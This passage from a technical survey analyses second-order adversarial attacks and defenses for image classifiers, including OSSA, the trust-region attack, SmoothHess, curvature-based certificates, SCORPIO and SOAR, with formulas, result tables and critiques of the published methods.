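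Taking more first-order steps can also find smaller perturbations. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the network that Mądry and colleagues released. For one image of a zero, the smallest perturbation the attack found had an L2 length of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000.

Random starts are harder to assess, because Li and colleagues' comparison does not include PGD with many restarts and the same number of gradients. They say that the noise helps their attack leave local maxima, which is also the purpose of restarts. But on this network, a random start on the surface of an L2 ball of radius 2 typically moves each of the 784 pixels by only 0.07, far short of the threshold at 0.3. Noise used only to choose where to compute a gradient does not count against the budget, so it can be much larger.

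The step length may matter too. Li and colleagues write PGD as moving by α times the raw gradient, while their own attack first scales the gradient to length 1. If they ran L2 PGD in that form, small gradients would have shortened its steps. The usual L2 version rescales the gradient, so its step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that adversarial training there has trouble reaching even the flat solution because the input has too many dimensions. The threshold explanation seems simpler. Colour photographs have pixel values across the whole range, so a network gains much less by ignoring small changes near 0 and 1. The evidence favours the explanation that noise exposes masked gradients after a change of norm, and none of it isolates a benefit from the dominant eigenvector.

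### The Fisher information metric

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, do compute a dominant eigenvector. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to its parameters. Statisticians usually apply it to a model's weights, but Zhao and colleagues keep the weights fixed and treat the image as the parameter. If gᵢ is the input gradient of the loss −log pᵢ that the network would have if class i were correct, the matrix is

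G = Σ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ.

The attack starts from the same KL divergence as virtual adversarial training, which is about ½ηᵀGη for a small perturbation η. Maximising this at a fixed length, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives Gη = λη. Every solution is an eigenvector, and the one with the largest eigenvalue is best. Power iteration takes a simple form here:

η ← Σ pᵢ(gᵢ·η)gᵢ, scaled to length 1.

The one-step spectral attack (OSSA) of Zhao and colleagues needs no second derivatives, only one gradient per class, which the attacker can reuse in every round. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it took 47.79 seconds, or 3.15 with about 200 classes sampled at random according to their probabilities.

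For a softmax classifier, gᵢ = Jᵀ(p − eᵢ), where eᵢ is 1 for class i and 0 elsewhere. Since the probabilities sum to one and Σpᵢeᵢ = p,

G = Jᵀ[Σ pᵢ(p − eᵢ)(p − eᵢ)ᵀ]J = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

This matrix equals the cross-entropy Hessian of a ReLU network almost everywhere, so an exact version of Li and colleagues' eigenvector attack would follow the same line as OSSA on such a network. So would virtual adversarial training with enough rounds, because Zhao and colleagues' matrix and Miyato and colleagues' matrix are both the Hessian of the same KL divergence at zero perturbation, although Zhao and colleagues write that the two differ. With smooth activations, the cross-entropy Hessian gains a term from the curvature of the scores, and its eigenvector can differ from OSSA's.

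G does not depend on the correct label, so OSSA has to choose the sign of η separately. It computes the loss at x + η and reverses η if the loss has not risen. When the budget exceeds 2|g·u₁|/λ₁, the quadratic model predicts a higher loss for both signs, and this test may keep the one with the smaller increase. The sign of g·u₁ would be a better guide and would require no extra computation if the attacker has already computed the gradient for every class.

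Zhao and colleagues compared OSSA with a single step along the gradient, searching for the shortest step in each direction that changes the prediction.

| Dataset and network | Gradient: success (%) | OSSA: success (%) | Gradient: mean L2 length | OSSA: mean L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 94.98 | 95.68 | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10, small VGG | 95.21 | 97.85 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

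The eigenvector shortened the perturbation on all three datasets, by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. These gains are modest, given that the attack computes ten gradients on the smaller datasets and about 200 on ImageNet, while the attack it was compared with computes one. PGD with the same number of gradients would be a fairer comparison.

The algebra suggests a small gap. In the earlier example with rivals at probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the more likely rival overtakes the correct class after almost the same distance along u₁ as along the gradient. Zhao and colleagues also prove their perturbation "optimal", but their proof uses only the fact that G does not send it to zero. G does not send the gradient of a ReLU classifier to zero either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the eigenvector to the gradient.

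OSSA perturbations transferred unevenly between MNIST networks. At an L2 length of 2.0, those made on ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 22.51% of the time on average. In the other direction, the average success rate was 80.52%, which Zhao and colleagues could not fully explain.

### Detecting attacks from eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of G may help a defender more than its eigenvector helps an attacker. On 800 images, Zhao and colleagues found that the size of the smallest successful perturbation shrank roughly linearly as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rose. Adversarial images also tended to have larger eigenvalues than normal ones. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to detect adversarial images from the 20 largest eigenvalues. With ten classes, G has rank at most nine, so at least 11 of these eigenvalues are zero apart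 from rounding error.

Detectors were compared by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Across five attacks, the eigenvalue detector's AUC ranged from 93.13% to 99.10% on MNIST and from 80.18% to 99.45% on CIFAR-10. It beat a combination of two earlier detection methods in nine of ten comparisons. On MNIST, a detector trained on examples from only one attack had an AUC of at least 89% on the others.

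None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the detector, and Zhao and colleagues cite work in which such attackers bypassed earlier detectors. An attacker might evade this one by pushing the image past the decision boundary until the network is as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one. With two classes, the non-zero eigenvalue of the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ in G is 0.5 at the boundary but 0.02 when the network is 99% certain. The eigenvalues of G would therefore return to their usual range unless the Jacobian J had grown.

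## The trust-region attack and provably closest adversarial examples

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation that changes a label doesn't know in advance which trust-region radius to use. The quadratic model also stays accurate farther from some images than from others. The trust-region attack of Yao and colleagues therefore adjusts the radius after each step, depending on how well the quadratic model predicted the result.

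### How the attack works

The attack lowers the score gap between the correct class t and a rival class i,

f(x) = z_t(x) − z_i(x),

where z_t and z_i are class scores before the softmax. When f falls below zero, the rival has overtaken the correct class. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, the score gap does not go flat when the network is very confident.

The attacker first chooses the rival with the smallest f/‖∇f‖, which would be the distance to the decision boundary if f were linear. The attack then repeats these steps until the label changes:

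1. Compute the gradient g of f at the current image and, if the network has smooth activations, its Hessian H.
2. Find the step δ that minimises m(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r.
3. Move by δ and clip the pixel values to their valid range.
4. Divide the actual change in f by the predicted change m(δ). If the ratio is above 0.9, multiply r by a constant greater than 1. If it is below 0.5, divide r by that constant. Otherwise keep r.

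Suppose the model predicts that the gap will fall by 2.0. If it falls by 1.9, the ratio is 0.95 and the radius grows. If it falls by only 0.8, the ratio is 0.4 and the radius shrinks. The attack keeps the step in both cases, whereas standard trust-region methods reject steps that turn out badly.

### Why ReLU networks make it a first-order attack

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula for the Hessian of a class score:

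∇²z_i = Σ Bᵀ diag(F ⊙ σ″) B, summed over the hidden layers.

For each layer, B is the Jacobian of the units' inputs with respect to the image, F holds the derivatives of the score with respect to the units' outputs, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function at each unit. ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. A ReLU unit has σ″ = 0 except at its kink, so every term is zero and the score gap has no curvature almost everywhere. The cross-entropy Hessian of a ReLU network is non-zero only because of the softmax, which the score gap does not include.

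On a ReLU network the model m(δ) is therefore g·δ. The best step is −rg/‖g‖ in L2 and −r·sign(g) in L∞, so the attack is gradient descent on the score gap with an automatic step length. The ratio in step 4 is exactly 1 unless the step crosses into another linear piece or is clipped to the pixel limits.

The attack's best-known result comes from this first-order version, which doesn't use the Hessian. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with ReLU units, it took 1.02 seconds per image, compared with 27.04 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On VGG-16, another ReLU network, it was 37.5 times faster.

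Yao and colleagues measure each perturbation's L2 length as a percentage of the image's length. On ResNet-50, their trust-region attack with an adaptive radius produced smaller perturbations on average than Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.14% against 0.19%), but its largest perturbation was bigger (2.3% against 1.1%). A version with a fixed radius did slightly better than the adaptive one, with an average of 0.13% and a maximum of 1.5%, but its radius had to be tuned by hand.

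A later benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), confirms that the attack is fast but imprecise. It scores attacks by how close they come to the smallest known perturbations. On one model, under an L∞ budget, the trust-region attack scored 83.8% to 84.9% with 13 or 14 gradient computations. A targeted version of APGD, from one of the same software libraries, scored 99.4% with 621. The two attacks took 3.5 and 169.1 seconds, respectively.

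### The Lanczos solver

With smooth activations, H is not zero and can have eigenvalues of both signs. Yao and colleagues then compute the step with the Lanczos algorithm, which builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, … that span the Krylov subspace. *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems* (2018) describes the method. It starts from q₁ = g/‖g‖ and repeats three operations:

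1. Compute Hqₖ and the number αₖ = qₖ·Hqₖ.
2. Subtract αₖqₖ from Hqₖ and, after the first round, also βₖ₋₁qₖ₋₁.
3. Call the length of the remainder βₖ, and divide the remainder by it to get qₖ₊₁.

In this basis H becomes a small tridiagonal matrix, with the α values on the diagonal and the β values just above and below it. For H = diag(10, 1) and g = (1, 1), two products give a matrix with 5.5 in both diagonal entries and 4.5 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the same as those of H.

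The solver then searches for the multiplier λ at which the small problem's solution has the right length. Each trial value of λ requires solving one tridiagonal system, which takes time proportional to the number of basis vectors. Lenders and colleagues stop enlarging the subspace when the residual (H + λI)δ + g is small enough. The residual's length is βₖ times the absolute value of the last coefficient in the small problem's solution, so checking it requires no extra product with H.

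With one Hessian-vector product, the step δ still lies along the gradient g, because the product gives only the curvature along g. Changing its direction takes the gradient and at least two products, which together need roughly as much compute as three gradients.

### The second-order test

Yao and colleagues tested the second-order version on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish activations. Swish multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, which gives a smooth curve similar to ReLU. Before the attack, the fully connected network had 62.4% accuracy and the AlexNet had 76.6%. Both versions of the attack used a fixed radius of 1. The table shows the remaining accuracy, in per cent, after a given number of steps.

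| Steps | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.63 | 47.84 | 51.51 | 50.96 |
| 2 | 33.70 | 33.37 | 28.17 | 26.97 |
| 3 | 22.24 | 21.49 | 12.45 | 10.73 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 7.39 | 2.61 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The Hessian helped at every step except the first one on the fully connected network. But the gain was small, at most 1.7 percentage points.

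Yao and colleagues say the second-order version takes significantly more computation but give no running times. They attribute the extra computation to the quadratic problem, which has no closed-form solution because it is non-convex. But the Lanczos method handles non-convex problems of this kind, so the Hessian-vector products probably account for most of the computation.

Each second-order step takes about as much computation as three gradients, so three second-order steps take as much as nine first-order steps. Nine first-order steps reduced the AlexNet's accuracy to 0.51%, while three second-order steps reduced it to 10.73%. This comparison unfairly favours the first-order attack, because each step can move the image by the full radius, so nine steps allow a perturbation three times as long as three steps do. A fair test would give the first-order attack nine steps of a third of the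 radius. Yao and colleagues did not run that test, so their results do not show whether the Hessian is worth the extra computation.

### Estimating the curvature of a ReLU network

Over distances long enough to cross kinks, a ReLU network's scores do bend. Averaging the exact Hessian over nearby points doesn't reveal this, because the average of zeros is zero. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, instead average the function first and differentiate afterwards. Let

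h(x) = E[f(x + d)], with d drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where f can be any output of the network. The smoothed function h has derivatives of every order, and its Hessian is

∇²h(x) = (1/σ²) E[d ∇f(x + d)ᵀ].

This formula comes from Stein's lemma, which turns the average of a derivative into an average of the function multiplied by Gaussian noise. The usual version for Hessians requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks do not have. Torop and colleagues prove that the formula still gives the Hessian of h if f has a bounded slope.

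For example, a single ReLU unit at its kink has gradient 1 when d is positive and 0 when d is negative. The formula therefore averages d/σ² for the positive draws and zero for the rest, which gives about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed curvature is about 4, although the exact second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink.

In practice the attacker draws many noise vectors d, computes the gradient for each, multiplies each gradient by its noise vector, and averages the products. Averaging the same gradients without multiplying by d gives the gradient of h with almost no extra computation. The attack of Li and colleagues used only this second average, in which the curvature terms for d and −d cancel. They don't cancel in the average of the products, because the noise vector and the curvature term change sign together.

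Torop and colleagues attacked ReLU networks in a single step, using the smoothed gradient and Hessian. They minimised the quadratic model of the predicted class's softmax probability within an L2 ball. The table shows the percentage of images that kept their original prediction, for some of the budgets they tested. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Information used | MNIST, ε = 0.75 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.0 |
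|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 56.0 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Gradient and exact Hessian | 55.3 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 48.8 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 48.0 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from smoothing the gradient. At a budget of 0.4, smoothing lowers the figure by 17 points, and adding the smoothed Hessian lowers it by another 2. Across all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, the smoothed Hessian gained at most 3.5 points, or seven of the 200 CIFAR-10 test images. At the largest CIFAR-10 budget, it made the attack weaker. The exact Hessian, which here contains only the curvature of the softmax, helped even less and sometimes weakened the attack.

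The solver may have weakened the second-order attack. To keep the problem small, Torop and colleagues searched only the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 they kept enough eigenvectors to cover 80% of the total. This discards any part of the gradient outside that subspace, whereas a Krylov subspace always contains the whole gradient.

They also measured how well each model predicts the network's score at random points near an image. On CIFAR-10, within a radius of 0.5, the mean squared error was 1.2 for the plain gradient, 0.086 for the smoothed gradient, and 0.022 for the smoothed gradient and Hessian together. Adding the Hessian makes the prediction much more accurate on average, but an attacker needs accuracy in the worst direction, and random points rarely lie near it.

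Every attack in the comparison takes one step, but the smoothed versions compute many gradients to choose it. A comparison with PGD at the same number of gradients would show whether using them for smoothing works better than using them to take more steps.

Storing the full Hessian is impractical for large images, so Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its top eigenvectors. An attacker could also store the noise vectors and gradients instead of the matrix. Multiplying the estimated Hessian by a vector then takes only dot products with the stored vectors, so the Lanczos solver could use the estimate directly.

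### Activation curvature and robustness

Every term in the formula for the score Hessian is multiplied by σ″, so the choice of activation function affects how much curvature an attacker can use. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) studies how this choice affects adversarial training. One of its activation functions is x·sigmoid(αx), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Setting α = 1 gives Swish, and raising α brings the function closer to ReLU.

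They trained networks with many values of α and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Robustness was highest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two network designs, three kinds of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Peak second derivative | Robust accuracy (%) |
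|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 48.08 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 51.69 |
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37 |
| x·sigmoid(14x) | 7 | 54.79 |

Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the pattern recurs across so many settings that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that a low peak limits the functions a network can express, while a high peak makes the loss too sharp. But x·sigmoid(αx) equals Swish(αx)/α, so multiplying the weights and biases before each activation by α, and dividing the weights after it by α, turns a network that uses x·sigmoid(αx) into a Swish network with the same outputs. The two networks can express the same functions, so α must matter through its effect on training, for example because the initial weights have a different scale relative to the activation.

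The evidence about sharpness concerns the weight Hessian, which Yu and colleagues measured on networks trained without adversarial examples. This evidence does not show whether the more robust networks have more or less input curvature. The peak of σ″ does not determine this either, because input curvature also depends on the size of the weights.

### Proving that an adversarial example is the closest

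Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack minimised a distance penalty plus a loss, and would have found the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex. Singla and Feizi show that the loss doesn't have to be convex if its curvature has a known limit, because the distance penalty can then be strong enough to make the sum convex.

Let f again be the score gap between the correct class and one rival, in a network with smooth activations. Suppose that at every possible input, all eigenvalues of f's Hessian lie between a negative number m and a positive number M. The closest point on the decision boundary between the two classes solves

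min ½‖δ‖² subject to f(x + δ) = 0.

Singla and Feizi replace the constraint with a multiplier η:

d(η) = min over δ of [½‖δ‖² + η f(x + δ)].

For an image that the network classifies correctly, the proof runs as follows.

1. At any boundary point f is zero, so the expression in brackets equals half the squared distance to that point. Its minimum d(η) therefore cannot exceed half the squared distance to the closest boundary point, whatever the value of η.
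2. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is I + η∇²f. If η is between 0 and −1/m, this matrix has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. The expression is then convex, and gradient descent can find its global minimum.
3. Within this range, the attacker looks for the η that makes d(η) largest. If f is still positive at the minimiser, η should be larger. If f is negative, η should be smaller.
4. If the search ends at a point where f is zero, d(η) is exactly half the squared distance to that point. By step 1, no boundary point is closer.

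If η reaches −1/m while f is still positive, the search has not found a boundary point. The length of δ is still a valid certificate that no shorter perturbation can make the rival overtake the correct class, but the true distance is larger.

The same method can find the worst perturbation within an L2 ball of radius ρ. The attacker minimises f(x + δ) + ½η(‖δ‖² − ρ²), which is convex if η ≥ −m. If the best δ has length exactly ρ, it is the worst perturbation in the ball. This is the optimality condition for the trust-region step, but it uses a curvature bound that holds at every input instead of the Hessian at one input, so it applies to the network itself and not just to the quadratic model.

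The proof is guaranteed to work when the gradient of f at the center of the ball is large compared with the product of the curvature and the radius. Let K be the larger of |m| and M. Within the ball, the gradient can change by at most Kρ, so if its initial length is more than 2Kρ, it stays longer than Kρ throughout. The worst point must then lie on the surface of the ball, with a multiplier η above K, which is inside the convex range.

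### The algorithm and how often the proof holds

For a fixed η, a Newton step on the closest-point problem would be −(I + ηH)⁻¹(δ + ηg), where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of f at the current point. Singla and Feizi replace H with K times the identity, which gives

−(δ + ηg)/(1 + ηK).

This is a gradient step whose length is guaranteed not to overshoot. The algorithm takes up to 20 such steps for each η and tries up to 30 values of η, halving the remaining range each time. It therefore computes up to 600 gradients per image, but no Hessian-vector products. The curvature limits determine which values of η are safe and how long the steps can be, and the gradient sets their direction.

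Singla and Feizi compute the limits from the network's weights. For a network with one hidden layer, they replace σ″ at each unit with its largest or smallest possible value and compute the extreme eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. For deeper networks, they combine the norms of the weight matrices, which gives a much looser limit. They therefore add γK to the training loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty, so that the network learns weights with a small K.

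The table shows how often the proofs succeed on MNIST for fully connected sigmoid networks. The "worst in ball" column uses a radius of 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Layers | γ | Accuracy | Proved worst in ball | Proved closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77 | 5.05 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30 | 100 | 44.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60 | 100 | 22.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22 | 0 | 0.01 |
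| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24 | 100 | 19.53 |

The proofs almost never succeed without the penalty. With it, the algorithm finds the worst perturbation in the ball for every image, but it finds the closest boundary point for fewer than half. One likely reason is that the boundary is often more than 0.5 away from the image, so the curvature limit has to keep the problem convex over a longer distance.

By default, Singla and Feizi search only for the closest point on the boundary between the correct class and the class with the second-highest score. A class with a lower score can have a closer boundary if its score gap to the correct class shrinks faster, so a complete proof for ten classes would require repeating the search for all nine incorrect classes. The search also ignores the limits on pixel values, so the closest point may not be a valid image.

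The certificates are useful even when they do not give the exact distance. Singla and Feizi compared them with CROWN, a method that bounds the network's slopes instead of its curvature. On a three-layer network trained without the penalty, CROWN certified a larger average distance, 0.246 against 0.069 for the curvature method. With a penalty of γ = 0.01, the curvature method certified 1.078 and CROWN 0.398.

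Singla and Feizi also trained networks on the perturbations their method finds, while penalising K. At an L2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST, they certified 69.79% of images for a two-layer network, 57.78% for three layers and 53.19% for four. The best competing training methods certified about 45% at each depth.

These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that most attacks target. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow fully connected networks classify it poorly. Their Hessian formula also covers convolutional layers, but they report only preliminary results for these, from a network with one convolutional layer. They add that finding the worst perturbation is still computationally hard in the worst case, even for smooth networks.

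## Training against the worst case of the quadratic model: SCORPIO and SOAR

Singla and Feizi's training penalty limits the curvature at every possible input, which is practical only for small networks. CURE, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises how much the input gradient changes when each training image is moved a short step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with CURE raised its accuracy from 0% to 36.3% against 20-step PGD with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training reached 43.7%.

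An attacker can exploit the loss's slope as well as its curvature, because a steep loss is easy to raise even if it is linear. Two methods from 2020 therefore penalise the worst case of the quadratic model Q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, which includes both. SCORPIO searches for the perturbation that maximises Q, and SOAR computes an upper bound on the maximum.

### How SCORPIO searches

SCORPIO, by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, uses the Frank-Wolfe method. At the current perturbation v, the gradient of Q is g + Hv. The method finds the point s in the budget that lies furthest along this gradient:

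- in L2, s = ε(g + Hv)/‖g + Hv‖₂;
- in L∞, s = ε·sign(g + Hv).

It then moves v a fraction γ of the way to s:

v ← (1 − γ)v + γs.

The new v lies between two allowed points, so it stays inside the budget without projection. The method never inverts H. It computes g once and Hv once per step, so N steps take N + 1 forward-backward passes through the network.

If H is positive semidefinite, as the exact Hessian of a ReLU classifier is almost everywhere, Q never falls. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so

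Q(s) ≥ Q(v) + (g + Hv)·(s − v).

The last term cannot be negative because s was chosen to maximize that product. The same argument applies to every point between v and s. Since Q is convex along this segment, it is highest at s, so the full step γ = 1 is best.

The guarantee can fail when the curvature is downward. At input B from the first section, the slope is 1, the second derivative is −4 and the budget is 0.5. The first full step goes to +0.5, where Q is 0. The gradient of Q there is −1, so the second step goes to −0.5, where Q is −1.

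In L2, with upward curvature, full steps starting from v = 0 lead to the trust-region step. For H = diag(10, 1), g = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the first three steps raise Q to 4.16, 5.99 and 6.05, and the last value matches the optimum to two decimals. The steps reach the optimum because every component of v keeps the sign of the corresponding component of g. Once v stops changing, it satisfies (λI − H)v = g with λ = ‖g + Hv‖/ε. Since the signs match, λ must be above the top eigenvalue, which is the condition for a global maximum. The exception is again the hard case, where g has no component along the dominant eigenvector.

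The L∞ version can stop at a corner of the box that doesn't maximize Q. In the earlier example with g = (1, 0.5), 4 on the diagonal of H and −3 off it, the first step reaches (1, 1), where Q is 2.5. At that corner g + Hv is (2, 1.5), and its signs give (1, 1) again, so the search stops there and misses the value of 7.5 at (1, −1).

### Training with SCORPIO

SCORPIO uses the quadratic model only to choose the perturbation v. It then adds a multiple of the rise in loss, L(x + v) − L(x), to the ordinary training loss. If the multiple is 1, L(x) cancels, leaving adversarial training with v as the attack.

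On CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained with one SCORPIO step kept 65.97% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Adversarial training with three PGD steps kept 62.81%, although it needs more passes per update. The two methods differ in both the choice of perturbation and the weight on the penalty, so the 3.2-point difference may not come from the Hessian.

PGD can also overstate robustness, but at this budget the error is usually small. Croce and Hein tested five other CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 0.5, and accuracy under AutoAttack was at most 1.8 points lower than under APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Those networks were trained with other methods, so the result supports SCORPIO's figure only indirectly.

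The trust-region step starts along the gradient and turns towards the dominant eigenvector of the Hessian as the budget grows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between those two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, which correspond to angles of about 65 and 26 degrees. The Hessian can therefore change the direction of an L2 attack much less on the fine-tuned network, which is a reason to expect quadratic attacks to help more against ordinary networks than against robust ones.

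### The bound on the loss gap

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts support the quadratic attack with the three-term bound mentioned earlier. In full, it says that the loss the attack reaches is below the true worst case by at most

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and M is again the limit on third derivatives. Qian and colleagues later reused this bound for their own attack.

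The bound is correct but holds for every perturbation in the ball, good or bad. Let a and b be any two of them, and let R be the error of the quadratic model. Then

L(x + a) − L(x + b) = g·(a − b) + ½(aᵀHa − bᵀHb) + R(a) − R(b).

The first term is at most 2ε‖g‖ because a and b are at most 2ε apart. The second is at most ε²‖H‖, half of the theorem's bound for that term. The two errors together add at most Mε³/3. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose b, so the theorem also holds when the attacker adds random noise or leaves the image unchanged.

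If b maximises Q, the first two terms add up to at most zero, which leaves the earlier bound of Mε³/3. If the search stops early, the gap is at most Mε³/3 plus the amount by which Q(b) falls short of the maximum. For an L∞ budget, that shortfall can be large, as in the corner example.

The same calculation also bounds the gap for an L2 gradient step. The step already maximises g·δ, so it can fall short only through curvature. If H is positive semidefinite, the gap is at most ½ε²‖H‖ + Mε³/3. The quadratic attack removes the ε² term, which matters little when the curvature is small or the gradient already points along the direction of highest curvature.

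With H = diag(10, 1), g = (1, 1) and ε = 1 as before, and an exactly quadratic loss (M = 0), the published bound on the gap is 22.8. The actual gap is 0 for the trust-region step and 1.89 for the gradient step, which has its own bound of 5.

### Frank-Wolfe on the loss itself

A finite difference over the whole perturbation estimates Hv as ∇L(x + v) − ∇L(x). Adding g gives ∇L(x + v), the true gradient at the perturbed image. With this estimate, SCORPIO's search is Frank-Wolfe on the loss itself instead of the quadratic model, and it requires no extra computation.

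Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) use this approach in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Their L∞ attack takes fractional steps, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of the signed gradients from each step. If the signs agree at every step, the perturbation ends at a corner of the box and has the greatest possible L2 length. If many signs flip, the signed gradients partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. Its length therefore measures how much the gradient turned, without computing a Hessian-vector product.

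With two steps, the length depends only on the share of gradient signs that differ between the clean image and the image after FGSM. As few as 10% of signs flipped in robust networks, while more than 30% always flipped in networks with catastrophic overfitting, the failure of one-step training described earlier.

Their training method, FW-ADAPT, measures this length on the first few batches of each pass through the data. If the length is above a threshold, FW-ADAPT halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the pass, since more steps would end in nearly the same place. Otherwise it adds two steps. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

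| Attack used in training | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 40.64 | 35.97 | 11.1 |
| PGD, two steps | 48.50 | 44.12 | 15.3 |
| FW-ADAPT | 49.67 | 45.09 | 16.9 |
| PGD, five steps | 49.88 | 45.46 | 28.3 |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.11 | 45.38 | 49.8 |

FW-ADAPT takes about a third as long as ten-step training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.4 points of the best result. It beats two-step PGD by only one point and takes 10% longer. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of every network in the table by 4 to 5 points, so FW-ADAPT shows no more sign of gradient masking than ordinary adversarial training.

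### SOAR's upper bound

Ma and colleagues proposed a penalty that needs no search in *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* (2020), later retitled *SOAR*. They fold the gradient and the Hessian into one matrix by giving the perturbation an extra entry, fixed at 1. Write w = (δ, 1) and let K be the matrix with H in its main block, g along the last row and column, and 1 in the corner. Multiplying out gives

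wᵀKw = δᵀHδ + 2g·δ + 1,

so Q(δ) = ½wᵀKw − ½.

Within an L2 budget, the squared length of w is at most ε² + 1. The product wᵀKw is at most this number times ‖K‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue of K, and therefore

max Q ≤ ½(ε² + 1)‖K‖ − ½.

For an L∞ budget with n input values, the squared radius of the enclosing ball, nε², replaces ε².

Finding ‖K‖ would take power iteration, so SOAR moves to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller. If z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of ‖Kz‖² is exactly the squared Frobenius norm. Splitting z into its first n entries z₁ and its last entry z₂ gives

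Kz = (Hz₁ + z₂g, g·z₁ + z₂).

One random z thus takes the gradient and a single Hessian-vector product.

The published bound mistakenly averages ‖Kz‖ here instead of taking the square root of the average of ‖Kz‖², which is larger. The average of ‖Kz‖ can be as low as 0.80‖K‖, the value for a rank-one matrix. As a result, if g and H are both zero, the supposed upper bound is negative at small budgets, although an attacker can always get Q = 0 by leaving the input unchanged. Multiplying the average by √(π/2), about 1.25, repairs the bound and makes the training penalty somewhat heavier.

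Even the correct bound is loose. In the example with H = diag(10, 1), the Frobenius version allows a rise of 9.8, against a true maximum of 6.05. At the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, it allows a rise of 1.51 where both the gradient and the curvature are zero. A constant offset does no harm in training, however, because only the part that depends on the weights affects the updates. That part comes from

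‖K‖²_F = ‖H‖²_F + 2‖g‖² + 1,

where the subscript marks the Frobenius norm. In effect, SOAR trains the network to have a small input gradient and a small input Hessian.

### Strong under PGD, weak under AutoAttack

Networks trained with SOAR did very well against PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but their robustness collapsed under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues had already encountered gradient masking at the clean image when they expanded the loss around it, so SOAR expands the loss around a perturbed image instead.

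It is easy to make the loss's derivatives small at one point without moving the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of 1 at an image, and the gap shrinks by 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at distance 1. The loss has slope 0.27 towards the boundary and curvature 0.20. Multiplying both scores by 10 leaves the boundary where it was but reduces the slope to 0.00045 and the curvature to 0.0045. At a distance of 2, well inside the wrong class, the quadratic model then predicts that the loss has risen by 0.01, when it has actually risen by 10.

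Almost all of that rise comes from the higher-order terms that Q omits. The guarantee of Mε³/3 still holds, but M has grown a thousandfold, and SOAR's penalty does not limit M. Training can therefore lower the worst case of the quadratic model while the worst case of the loss rises.

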